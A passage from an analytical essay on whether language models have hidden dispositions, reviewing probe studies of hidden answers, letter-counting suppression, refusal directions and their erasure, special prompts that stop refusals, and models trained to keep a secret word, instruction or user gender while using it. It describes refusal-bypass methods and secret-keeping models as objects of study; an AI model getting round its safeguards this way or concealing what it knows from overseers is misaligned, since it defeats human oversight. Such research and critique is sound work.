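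"Volvo Buses" did not appear in any of the 1,000 samples. "Volvo" did, and it also counts as correct, so Gemma sometimes answered the question correctly. The probe's highest score is only 0.465, so using it to judge each answer separately, with the usual cut-off of 0.5, would reject all six. K measures only the order of the scores, so a model can have perfect knowledge by this definition even if the probe assigns the right answer a probability below 0.5.

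### What 1,000 samples can show

Suppose a model gives an answer with probability p. The chance that the answer is missing from n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 samples, this falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If an answer never appears in 1,000 samples, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is at most about 0.3 per cent. At 0.3 per cent, it would appear about 3,000 times if people asked the same question a million times. It may also be much rarer. An answer with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly be missing from 1,000 samples, but would have a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a million uses.

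The bound applies to a single question chosen in advance. If a model had a 0.3 per cent chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, it would still give no correct answer to about 50 of them in 1,000 samples per question. So if a researcher tests many questions and picks out those the model never answered correctly, its chance of answering some of them correctly may be above 0.3 per cent.

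Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, instead of sampling, avoids this uncertainty. Every answer has a nonzero probability when a program samples from the full distribution, so a model literally never gives an answer only if the program restricts the choice of tokens, for example by always taking the most probable one.

Accounts that define a disposition by the proportion of cases in which it shows itself need a minimum proportion. We wouldn't call a mug fragile if it would break in only three drops out of a thousand. Likewise, on Manley and Wasserman's account, a model that gives an answer at most 0.3 per cent of the time is not disposed to give it, by ordinary standards. But their threshold depends on context. If a product handled a million requests for somebody's home address and the model revealed it 3,000 times, that would be a good reason to say the model was disposed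 to reveal it.

Gebharter and Fischer's account doesn't depend on a threshold, because it requires only that the stimulus make the response more probable. A question about the Volvo B58 presumably makes "Volvo Buses" more probable than a question about the weather does, even if the probability remains tiny. On their account, Gemma would be disposed to give this answer even though it didn't appear in 1,000 samples.

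### Likely answers that lose

Other missing answers are much more probable than "Volvo Buses". In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers among the tokens that a model considered likely but didn't choose. In their example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the correct answer, "Olympia". When they tested Llama-3-8B on questions drawn from Wikipedia data, its five most probable tokens included a match for the right answer in 37 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on how well known the subject was.

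These figures are probably too high, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, as "lymph" does with "Olympia". A longer list of tokens is more likely to contain a match by chance, so the paper's figure of about 90 per cent for the top hundred tokens is weak evidence that the model has stored the right answers.

A second experiment provides better evidence. The prompt told the models to say "unsure" if they didn't know the answer. Tao and colleagues then excluded "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the most probable remaining token and let the model continue from there. On the best-known subjects, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B from 11.2 to 23.0 per cent. The model produced these extra correct answers without a trained probe, so for those questions the option to say "unsure" seems to have hidden an answer the model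 could give. But Llama-3-8B improved by only 3.8 points, although more than half of its original replies were uninformative, so most of those replies were not hiding a correct answer.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe a model with only 0.6 billion parameters that had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, but the model answered YES every time. The experimenters calculated the margin between the two possible answers:

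m = logit(YES) − logit(NO).

The margin was always positive, but in a randomly chosen pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the larger margin 88.7 per cent of the time. A probe ranked such pairs correctly 96.4 per cent of the time, so most of what it found was already in the output logits.

Subtracting about 2.93 from every margin raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Suppose the margin is 4 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one. The model says YES to both because both margins are positive, but after the subtraction they are 1.07 and −0.93, and both answers are right. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, moving the average margin almost to zero and raising accuracy to about 82 per cent. With the same weights, the model was usually disposed to say NO to invalid conclusions when the prompt included the examples,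 but not when it left them out.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge comes from a badly placed threshold. That doesn't explain the gap for Gemma, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

A person may be able to confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051 but be unable to find the factors of 8,051 when asked. They are disposed to accept the answer when someone offers it. Being disposed to answer "83 and 97" when asked for the factors is a different disposition with a different stimulus, and we wouldn't say that the person had it but something masked it.

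In *Inside-Out*, the probe scores "Volvo Buses" only after the experimenter has put that answer into the input. Its success therefore doesn't show that any layer favours "Volvo Buses" when Gemma receives the question alone. But in the toy model, layer 10 favours "Canberra" during the same run that ends in "Sydney". Without similar evidence for Gemma, there is no reason to think that it began to form the answer "Volvo Buses" and that something then blocked it.

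The probe, not Gemma, ranks the answers, using information in Gemma's activations. P(True) comes closer to measuring a disposition of the model, because the model itself judges whether an answer is true, but this is still a disposition to judge an answer that someone else has supplied.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between recognising and producing in a larger study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model can answer four differently worded questions about it. Two of these questions reverse the direction of the fact. For example, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The models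 did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they only had to pick it from a list.

Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were frontier models at the time, and found that they encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they still could not recall 25 to 33 per cent. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they encoded but did not know directly.

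Reasoning can help even when it has no content. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This raised the share of correct first answers on one set of factual questions from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent. The repeated sentence contains no information about the questions, so the extra correct answers must have come from the weights. Real reasoning helped more, partly because models recall related facts before answering. The model at first gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but gave the right one after listing the earlier kings.

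These models are disposed to give some answers only after further computation. An answer missing from 1,000 immediate replies may therefore be common when the model can reason first, so the claim that a model never says something is incomplete unless it states the conditions under which the model was asked.

### Counting letters

Letter counting avoids one weakness of the Volvo case, because the probe can read activations from a prompt that doesn't contain the answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were evenly split among 1, 2 and 3, and the models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

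Linear probes could still predict the count, whether or not the model's answer was right. In Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy was above 90 per cent in the first layers when they read individual tokens, and above 80 per cent at the last token of the word. It dropped below 80 per cent at the end of the prompt, where the model has to predict the count. The model seems to lose some of the information by that point.

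Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that the models got wrong. They measured the gap between the probability of the wrong answer the model gave and that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap widened by about 4 percentage points in the feed-forward network of the second-to-last layer, then by 9 in the attention of the last layer and by 8 in its feed-forward network. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the widening happened in the last feed-forward network. They conclude that these late components suppress the correct answer, and they found a similar pattern in larger and instruction-tuned models.

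The trace resembles the late fall of the forbidden word in Rana's experiment, but a wider gap doesn't always mean that the right answer has become less likely, even relative to the wrong one. Suppose the last layer raises the probability of "1" from 10 to 60 per cent and that of the correct "2" from 5 to 30 per cent. The gap grows from 5 to 30 points, although the right answer has become six times as likely and its odds against "1" haven't changed. The last layer might simply make the model more likely to answer with a number.

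Activation patching gives more direct evidence, at least for one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B. The experimenters took the head's output from a prompt where the model favoured the right count and copied it into a run with a different word or letter. This made the model favour that count less, by 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two runs, so the head does work against the right answer. One could test whether the earlier layers are disposed to give the right count by deleting the late components and seeing whether the correct numbers appear.

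### When the probe supplies the answer

A probe with high accuracy may be computing part of the answer itself. It is then a mimic, like the grenade on the iron pot, because the model and the probe together produce a correct answer that the model alone is not disposed to give.

Memorisation is the simplest way for a probe to give correct answers without reading them from the model. A probe trained on many examples of "apple" with the label 2 could learn to output 2 for "apple" without using any information about letters from the model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. A control task gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains a probe to predict the labels. The labels correspond to nothing the model has learned, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy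 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 90 per cent on the real task and 85 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 90 per cent shows little about the model.

Datta and colleagues didn't use control tasks, because no word or token in their training data appears in their test data, so memorising the training words wouldn't help a probe on the test. They add that the letters in a token can't be worked out from its identification number, and that a simple linear probe has little capacity to memorise. Their main reason is a good one, because a random label for an unseen word is unpredictable. Every probe would fail the control task, and the comparison would be uninformative.

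But a probe can contribute to the answer without memorising words. Splitting the data by word still allows "distribution" to appear in the training set and "distributions" in the test set. Longer words also tend to contain more of any common letter, so a probe that detected only length could beat chance.

Using a separate probe for each letter raises a bigger problem. A model might represent the spelling of every word it reads, whichever letter the prompt asks about. The probe for "i" could then add up the features that indicate an "i", which a linear probe can do. In that case the model encodes only the spelling, and the probe computes the count. The high accuracy for single tokens in the first layers fits this explanation. One could test it by asking the model about the letter "t" and applying the probe for "i" to the same activations. If that probe still counted the "i"s just as well,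 it would be reading the spelling and not a count the model had worked out.

Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, products and answers in the training questions separate from those in the test. They also trained classifiers on the text alone, which scored between 49 and 51 per cent when chance was 50. A probe on the activations of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored 64 per cent. The probe is therefore unlikely to have learned the test facts in training, or to have merely recognised the typical wording of a correct answer.

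Their method also avoids a problem with probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, which can succeed by detecting that the question is hard. Ranking several answers to the same question rules this out, since the question is equally hard for all of them. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that a probe for correctness often works about as well on a different model's activations, partly because models tend to fail on the same questions. On factual questions where two models differed, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 per cent, but they gave none in mathematics.

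The information in *Inside-Out* thus probably does come from the model. The probe turns it into a choice of answer, which it learned to do from thousands of labelled examples. We can correctly say that Gemma together with its probe is disposed to choose "Volvo Buses" from the list, but saying this of Gemma alone would credit it with a step that the probe performs.

### Hidden, but not on purpose

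Researchers often call such answers "hidden", and Villuri and colleagues use "concealed" for a verdict that a probe can read but the output logits don't reflect. Neither term implies that the model is trying to hide anything. Some researchers, however, have described mismatches between probes and outputs as lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested that description on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one mismatch, a model gave "yes" a probability of 70 per cent when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe favoured "no".

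If models regularly knew the truth and said something else, the probe should often be confidently right when the output is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of such cases in only one of three datasets, where the probe also made many errors. In most other mismatches, either the probe or the output was uncertain. Combining the two beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the outputs contained some correct information that the probe had missed. Liu and colleagues also point out that even a confident mismatch doesn't by itself show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

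The letter-counting models show no sign of such a choice. Qwen2.5-3B answers 1 when the right count is 2 or 3, but also when it is 1. A model trying to hide the count would have no reason to reveal it in a third of cases. A fixed answer can still hide something, as when an official says "no comment" to every question. But we think the official is hiding something because we know of a reason to, and because the official might talk to someone else. A similar case for a model would require evidence that its answer changed depending on who was asking or how the answer would be used.

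Another, simpler explanation for the model that always said YES is that its base version already leaned heavily towards YES, before any training on human preferences. A larger base model did not. Four examples in the prompt were enough to remove the lean.

In Rana's experiment, the late layers made a forbidden word less likely, which helped the model follow the prompt. In letter counting, the late layers seem to make the requested number less likely. A drop in a word's probability in the last layers can therefore help a model follow an instruction or prevent it from doing so, and the drop alone doesn't show whether it has a purpose.

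## What a refusing model would have answered

Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests. Chatbots usually refuse to help with a crime, and they also refuse some questions that are merely awkward, such as how many members of a profession abuse drugs. The model may have an answer that it doesn't give, or it may have none. Researchers can stop many models from refusing by altering their activations or changing the prompt, and the models then usually answer. But the intervention may produce an answer the model was never disposed to give, so getting an answer this way doesn't show that it was there all along.

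### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction in the residual stream that separates harmful requests from harmless ones on average and seemed to control refusal. When they erased it, the models complied with many harmful requests that they normally refuse. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests; for example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

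Erasing the direction had little effect on most models' scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. But accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. In Yi 34B, for example, it fell from 55.4 to 51.9 per cent. Arditi and colleagues point out that these questions are close to the ones that models refuse. They also say it is unclear what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes its effect, but the direction might represent harm or danger.

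The difference affects what the model's answer shows about its dispositions. If the direction represents refusal, erasing it removes what kept the model from answering. If it represents harm, erasing it makes the model respond as if the request were harmless. A pharmacist who unsuspectingly sells a drug to a poisoner hasn't shown a disposition to sell drugs to known poisoners.

Later work at least partly supports the first interpretation. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes two revisions from 2025. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and models could still represent a request as harmful after a prompt had stopped them from refusing it. Wollschläger and colleagues found that whole families of directions, rather than a single one, can control refusal.

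### More kinds of refusal, and longer decisions

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of requests. Some requests concerned crime or hate speech, while others were incomplete, had no definite answer, asked for something the model couldn't do, or assumed the model was human. Each set had its own direction. Two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are the same, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

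Adding almost any of these directions strongly enough made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the directions for unsafe requests produced remarks about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few features from a large set. They found some features shared by all the kinds of refusal and many specific to one or a few kinds.

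Erasing a direction separated the kinds of refusal better than adding one. When the experimenters erased the direction for unsafe requests, refusals on safety grounds largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the sets unrelated to safety. Erasing a direction based on a mixture of all eleven sets reduced refusals of every kind. So the kinds overlap, but one can remove some without removing the rest.

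Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply, complicate the finding in another way. Whether an ordinary chat model refuses is determined by the time it produces its first word, but in a reasoning model this can be determined anywhere in the chain. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 requests, with five chains of thought per request and five replies per chain. The replies varied much less when the chain was the same, so the chain influences whether the model refuses. In one small model, the first sentence of the chain sometimes determined the outcome. The model refused in all 15 continuations of one opening sentence, and complied almost fully after another with nearly the same meaning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

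Erasing a direction made all four models comply more often, though it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent.

Some of these models complied without intervention with requests that they refused at other times. When they refuse, they resemble Hájek's fragile glass that survives a blow by luck. A model that complies after two of its five chains of thought may be disposed to comply under the account in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, depending on what proportion the context demands. A reasoning model may therefore be disposed to answer even if it refuses once.

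### What refusal depends on

A model might refuse because of everything it represents about right and wrong, or because of a much narrower signal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this mainly on OLMo-3, an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of training. The model's representation of moral content formed while it learned to predict text. Later training rotated this representation once, by about 40 degrees, but didn't rebuild it. The refusal direction came almost entirely from the later training. Its cosine similarity with the nearest equivalent in the base model was 0.155, and a strict estimate of the chance level was about 0.07.

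Reblitz-Richardson then used activation patching on 42 pairs of matched requests, copying more and more dimensions of the moral representation from one request to the other. The table shows what share of a full patch's effect each partial patch reproduced, first for the model's moral judgement and then for refusal.

| Dimensions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
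| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The effect on judgement kept growing, while the effect on refusal levelled off near 0.33, about what a single direction for harm had produced. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a signal of harm and not on the broader moral content that affects judgement. The sample is small, and a confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero.

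Not all other models follow this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral representation affected refusal about as much as judgement (0.85 and 0.79), and the result for a Qwen model was unclear. OLMo and Llama also differed when Reblitz-Richardson erased the refusal direction. In OLMo, the refusal rate dropped from 25 per cent to zero, while the accuracy of moral judgements barely changed, from 75 to 73 per cent. In Llama, moral accuracy fell from 75 to about 60 per cent, although erasing random directions left it at about 75. Refusal in OLMo is thus largely a separate addition to a working model, whereas in Llama it shares more of its mechanism with the rest of the model.

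### "Cannot answer" and "will not answer"

"I can't help with that" may mean that a model has no answer, or that training has taught it not to give one. In the terms that Harding and Sharadin use for capabilities, a model that cannot answer would fail even if it "tried". A model that will not answer would succeed if it "tried", but it is disposed to refuse. ("Will not" doesn't imply that the model has made a choice.)

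*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four matched questions. One question in a set might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for the number of a real private individual. The other two are similar questions that a model can properly answer. The experimenters kept only the sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the results come from clear cases.

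Safety refusals and refusals from ignorance shift a model's activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agree most. Probes trained on safety refusals also recognised refusals from ignorance 80 to 86 per cent of the time, but probes trained on refusals from ignorance recognised safety refusals only 58 to 63 per cent of the time, where chance was 50.

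The reason for a refusal becomes most visible in the last layers. The logit lens showed that the direction common to both kinds of refusal favours words like "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between them separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", because the refusal seems to form before the reason for it. But the probes perform unequally even in early layers, so the two kinds of refusal already differ there.

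This overlap is a problem for anyone who removes refusals to find out what a model has learned. Intervening on the part that the two kinds of refusal share may remove both. A model that had an answer but refused to give it might then do so, while a model that had no answer would have to make one up, and the two replies might look equally confident.

Checking the new answers for accuracy helps when the questions have factual answers. The pattern Joad and colleagues found is also a rough clue, because if a model still refuses after the safety direction is removed, the refusal probably has some other cause. Even then, the model may be able to answer. For example, if someone asks "How tall is it?" without saying what "it" is, the model may be able to answer once they say what they mean.

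### Predicting refused answers from neutral sentences

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) looked for answers that a model refuses to give by examining its activations on prompts that don't ask for those answers. They used two instruction-tuned Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Yi-6B-Chat, with 6 billion. The questions asked for numbers about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. Many of these numbers, such as the average IQ of an occupation, are ill-defined or impossible to measure reliably. Shrivastava and Holtzman don't endorse any of the answers and were interested only in what the models would say.

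On average the models refused 63 per cent of the time, but the rate depended heavily on the model and the question:

| Question | Gemma 9B refused | Gemma 2B refused | Yi 6B refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ of an occupation | 80.2% | 84.1% | 22.4% |
| Percentage of women in an occupation | 10.3% | 100% | 6.7% |
| Average income of an occupation | 0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Homicide rate of a country | 61.7% | 100% | 4.1% |
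| Population of a country | 0% | 82.9% | 1.4% |
| IQ of an invented person | 99.8% | 32.4% | 81.9% |
| Height of an invented person | 0% | 100% | 88.8% |

The experimenters obtained answers with two prompts that usually stop a model from refusing. One worked every time and the other about 81 per cent of the time. They also gave each model neutral sentences that began "This document describes" and ended with the name of a country, occupation or person, and recorded the activations at the last token. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict each model's answers under the two prompts.

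They tested the probes on examples held out of training, using the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual answers. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in the answers that a straight line accounts for, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to 49 per cent of the variation and one of 0.9 to 81 per cent.

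In the larger Gemma model, correlations were around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. The probes did considerably worse in the two smaller models, although many correlations were still around 0.6. Countries gave the best results on average, and the correlation for a country's average IQ exceeded 0.8 in every model. These figures are probably a little high, because Shrivastava and Holtzman report the best layer for each question.

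The result is still striking because the neutral sentence doesn't mention IQ, income or crime. The answers under the special prompts must depend at least partly on what the model already associates with a country or an occupation. But the activations needn't contain a ready-made answer. They might represent how much training a job requires and how well it pays, for example, and a probe could combine these to predict the IQ the model will state. The model might work out its answer in a similar way, but only when asked. The probes for counting letters raised the same problem.

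The activations also come from a run in which the model doesn't refuse. So the probes don't show that the model works out an answer to the awkward question and then suppresses it. Showing that would require reading the activations while the model was refusing.

### The base model and the comparisons

Shrivastava and Holtzman next asked whether the information dates from before the models learned to refuse. They trained probes on each base model's activations and the direct answers it gave without special prompts, then applied the probes unchanged to the instruction-tuned models. For many questions, particularly about countries, these probes predicted the tuned model's answers about as well as probes trained on the tuned model itself. For other questions they did much worse, often where the original probes had also done badly.

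When this transfer works, it is better evidence than the first experiment. A probe trained on answers under a special prompt could have learned some quirk of that prompt, but a probe from the base model was trained without those answers. Its success suggests that later training preserved both the information and roughly the way the model represents it.

However, correlation does not depend on the scale of the answers. Suppose the base model gives three occupations scores of 90, 100 and 110, while the tuned model gives them 100, 120 and 140. The correlation is 1, although the two models' scores differ for every occupation. So this experiment can show that a refusing model would have ranked occupations in much the same way as its base model, but not which scores it would have given.

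The last experiment tested whether the models use the information for anything else. The experimenters drew 15,000 random pairs for each question and asked which of the two had more of some quality, for example which of two countries had more income inequality. They turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(the model picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

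If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model should pick A about 73 per cent of the time. The experimenters compared the order of these scores with the order of the probe's predictions. In the larger Gemma model, the rank correlation for occupations was above 0.7 for both IQ and the percentage of women. The results for countries were stronger on average. Part of that difference may come from the sampling, because 15,000 pairs include each country about 135 times but each occupation only about 32 times.

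Shrivastava and Holtzman take the agreement as a sign that the models actively use the decoded information. This goes further than the evidence, because they didn't alter the information to see whether the comparisons changed. The models also usually refuse to make such comparisons, so the experimenters again used a special prompt. The larger Gemma model refused to state the percentage of women for only about one occupation in ten, so most of those answers were never hidden. The IQ result is more relevant, since the model refused about four times in five.

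### Weak results and invented answers

The probes did much worse for political leaders and invented people. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that answers under the special prompts may vary too much to follow any one representation, or that the models may have no linear representation of these qualities. A simpler explanation for invented people is that a model can't have learned the IQ of someone whose name the experimenters have just made up, so any number it gives is made up too. Models can also make up such answers without the special prompts, since the larger Gemma model never refused to state an invented person's height.

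Political leaders are a less clear case. If the correlation is weak, the model may have learned how many children a president has but not retrieve the number when it processes a neutral sentence about the president. The neutral sentence would then be the wrong place to look for the number. Or the model may have learned nothing about the less famous leaders on the list and be guessing.

In another experiment, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained new probes on activations from the special prompts themselves. With the prompt that always worked, the correlations rose by more than 0.1 in almost every case. With the other, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. They say that the models may be making up answers in response to the particular prompt, but later they call the improvement slight and take it as evidence that the prompts uncover existing "beliefs". An increase from 0.7 to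 0.8 raises the share of variation explained from 49 to 64 per cent, which isn't negligible. But it isn't clear evidence that the models are making up answers, because the special prompts contain the question and the neutral sentences don't. Activations taken just before an answer should therefore predict it better even if the model is recalling something it had already learned.

A more direct check would use the questions that a model doesn't refuse. The larger Gemma model always gives the income of an occupation when asked, so we could compare those answers with its answers to the same questions under a special prompt. If they matched, we would have some reason to trust the special prompt on the questions that the model does refuse. If they didn't, the prompt would be changing the answers as well as stopping the refusals.

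### Does removing refusal reveal a disposition or create one?

A rubber ball will shatter if someone freezes it and then drops it, but it wasn't fragile before, because freezing gave it the structure that makes it shatter. A glass packed in a box is already fragile, because unpacking it doesn't change the structure that makes it break.

We can't usually point to the corresponding structure in a language model, so we need indirect ways to tell whether an intervention is more like unpacking or freezing. Four criteria seem useful:

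- The change is small and specific.
- The model's other abilities survive it.
- Independent ways of getting an answer lead to the same answer.
- The model uses the content elsewhere, when nobody has removed its refusals.

Erasing a single direction does well on the first criterion. The change is small, since a residual stream has thousands of dimensions. It is also specific, since erasing a random direction has far less effect. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) confirmed this difference in several kinds of model. But a small change can also create a disposition, just as a scratch can make a strong pane of glass easy to break. Adding the refusal direction is as small and specific a change as erasing it, and it made a model warn people about yoga. We wouldn't say the model was disposed to give that warning all along.

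Tugby's idea that removing an obstacle shouldn't add anything positive explains the difference between these two interventions, but removing something doesn't always reveal a masked disposition. Suppose a calculator works out 9 − 4 and someone disables the part that handles the minus sign, so the display shows 13. The change removes something small and adds nothing, but the calculator had no masked disposition to answer 13. Something similar could happen in a model if the erased direction contributed to the content of the answer as well as to the refusal.

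An answer is therefore weaker evidence of what the intact model was disposed to say if removing refusal also damaged the model's other abilities. Similarly, freezing a ball also stops it from bouncing, which is a sign that the cold has changed the material and not just removed an obstacle. The original 13 chat models did well apart from a drop on TruthfulQA. OLMo-3 also did well, but Llama's moral judgements got worse. The reasoning models did worst, losing up to 30 per cent on harmless problems, which means that the experimenters removed more than refusal.

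Independent methods are less likely to agree by accident. The disabled calculator gives 13, but an intact calculator of the same type would never give that answer. For refused questions in general, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that unaltered models can pick out correct answers to questions they refuse when asked openly, and that erasing the refusal direction leaves those choices essentially unchanged. For the numbers about countries and occupations, the base model is the best independent check. The original probes are less independent because they were trained on the same answers they predict.

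Two methods can also look independent when they aren't. Arditi and colleagues examined a string of text that stops a small Qwen model from refusing, and found that it strongly suppresses the refusal direction. Adding such a string to a prompt and erasing the direction might therefore produce the same answer because both interfere with the model in the same way. The study covered only one string and one model, so other prompts may work differently.

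The fourth criterion would give the most convincing evidence, because it doesn't require anyone to stop the model from refusing. Shrivastava and Holtzman imagine someone who mentions their occupation and asks what to study. A model that associates the occupation with low intelligence might recommend an easier subject, even though it would refuse to estimate the occupation's average IQ. If the advice followed the probe's predictions, and changed when an experimenter altered the activations the probe reads, the model would be using an estimate it refuses to state. Nobody has reported this experiment for these models. The pairwise comparisons are a partial substitute, but they needed a special prompt.

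There is a fairly good case that the special prompt reveals a disposition on many of the questions about countries and some about occupations, at least in the larger Gemma model. The prompt doesn't change the weights, the answers follow associations the model also shows on a neutral sentence, and the base model often gives the same answers. For an invented person's IQ, the prompt creates the answer. The evidence about political leaders is inconclusive.

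### A masked answer or a lost disposition?

Suppose a model passes all four tests, so that removing its refusals reveals an answer it would otherwise have given. Philosophers who disagree about whether a thing can mask its own dispositions will also disagree about whether the refusing model was disposed to give that answer.

On Handfield and Bird's view, the refusing model is like the reactor whose fail-safe always works. The awkward question itself triggers the refusal, and the mechanism is in the weights, so neither the model nor any exact copy of it is disposed to answer. If the base model had that disposition, training removed it. Erasing the refusal direction would then produce a different model that has the disposition, even if almost everything that underlies it was already present in the refusing model.

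Ashwell and Tugby can say instead that the refusing model is still disposed to answer, but training has given it an intrinsic mask, like the indigestible skin of the poisonous berry. This description fits best if the refusal mechanism is a distinct part that one can remove without disturbing the rest, so it suits OLMo-3 better than Llama. Removing refusal from Llama also changes how the model judges right and wrong, which makes it a little more like aluminium with its protective layer.

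The special prompts raise a different question because they don't change the weights. Even the simple conditional analysis implies that if a model would answer the question when given a special prompt with it, the model is disposed to answer when given both. Handfield and Bird can accept this without accepting that the model is disposed to answer when given the question alone. On Vetter's account, the model can give the answer in some surroundings with its present weights, and how strongly it is disposed to do so depends on how easily those surroundings could arise.

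But a prompt can also supply an answer, as the hidden instruction to say "Atlantis" did. The answers about occupations differ from that case because the same special prompt leads to different numbers for different occupations, and the probes can often predict these differences from a sentence that doesn't contain the prompt. So the prompt stops the refusal and may shift all the numbers up or down, but much of the difference between occupations comes from the model.

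## Models trained to keep a secret

When a special prompt gets a model to state the average IQ of an occupation, it is hard to tell whether the model was hiding that answer or made it up, because there is no independent record of what it was hiding. Experimenters can avoid this problem by training a model to hide something they chose. If they train it to conceal the word "gold", they can check whether a method for reading its activations recovers "gold".

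### A word, an instruction and a gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact without stating it. The word models play a guessing game in which they give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. For the instruction model, each prompt contains an extra instruction, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The model obeys the instruction but won't say what it is. One gender model answers as though every user were a woman, and another as though every user were a man. If a user asks how much iron they need, the female version recommends 18 milligrams a day and the male version 8. Both have learned to say they can't tell when asked the user's gender.

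The secret word never appears in a word model's training data. If the word is "gold", the model has to infer it from hints, such as a clue about Olympic victories and wedding rings. The data include 300 conversations that hint at the word and 150 that show a refusal to say it. The data for a gender model include 500 examples that depend on the user's gender and 150 refusals to state it. Each model learns both the secret and the refusal in a single training run, with the examples mixed into about ten times as much unrelated chat so that the secret doesn't leave an unrealistically obvious trace.

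To test whether the models use their secrets, the experimenters asked the word models to pick any word and give a hint about it. They gave the instruction model encoded instructions it had never seen, and asked the gender models questions whose right answer differs for women and men. All three kinds did far better than the original models, and about as well as an original model with the secret in its prompt.

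The models rarely give the secret away when someone demands it. An auditor, a smaller language model that saw only the replies to such demands, named the secret word in 1.1 per cent of cases, so the replies can't have contained it much more often than that. For gender, an auditor that learns nothing from the reply will still be right half the time. If a share d of the replies disclose the gender, and the auditor guesses at random on the rest, its success rate is

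d + (1 − d)/2.

The actual rate was 50.45 per cent, which makes d about 0.9 per cent. The rate is uncertain by nearly 3 points, so d could be as high as 7 per cent.

### What the auditor could recover

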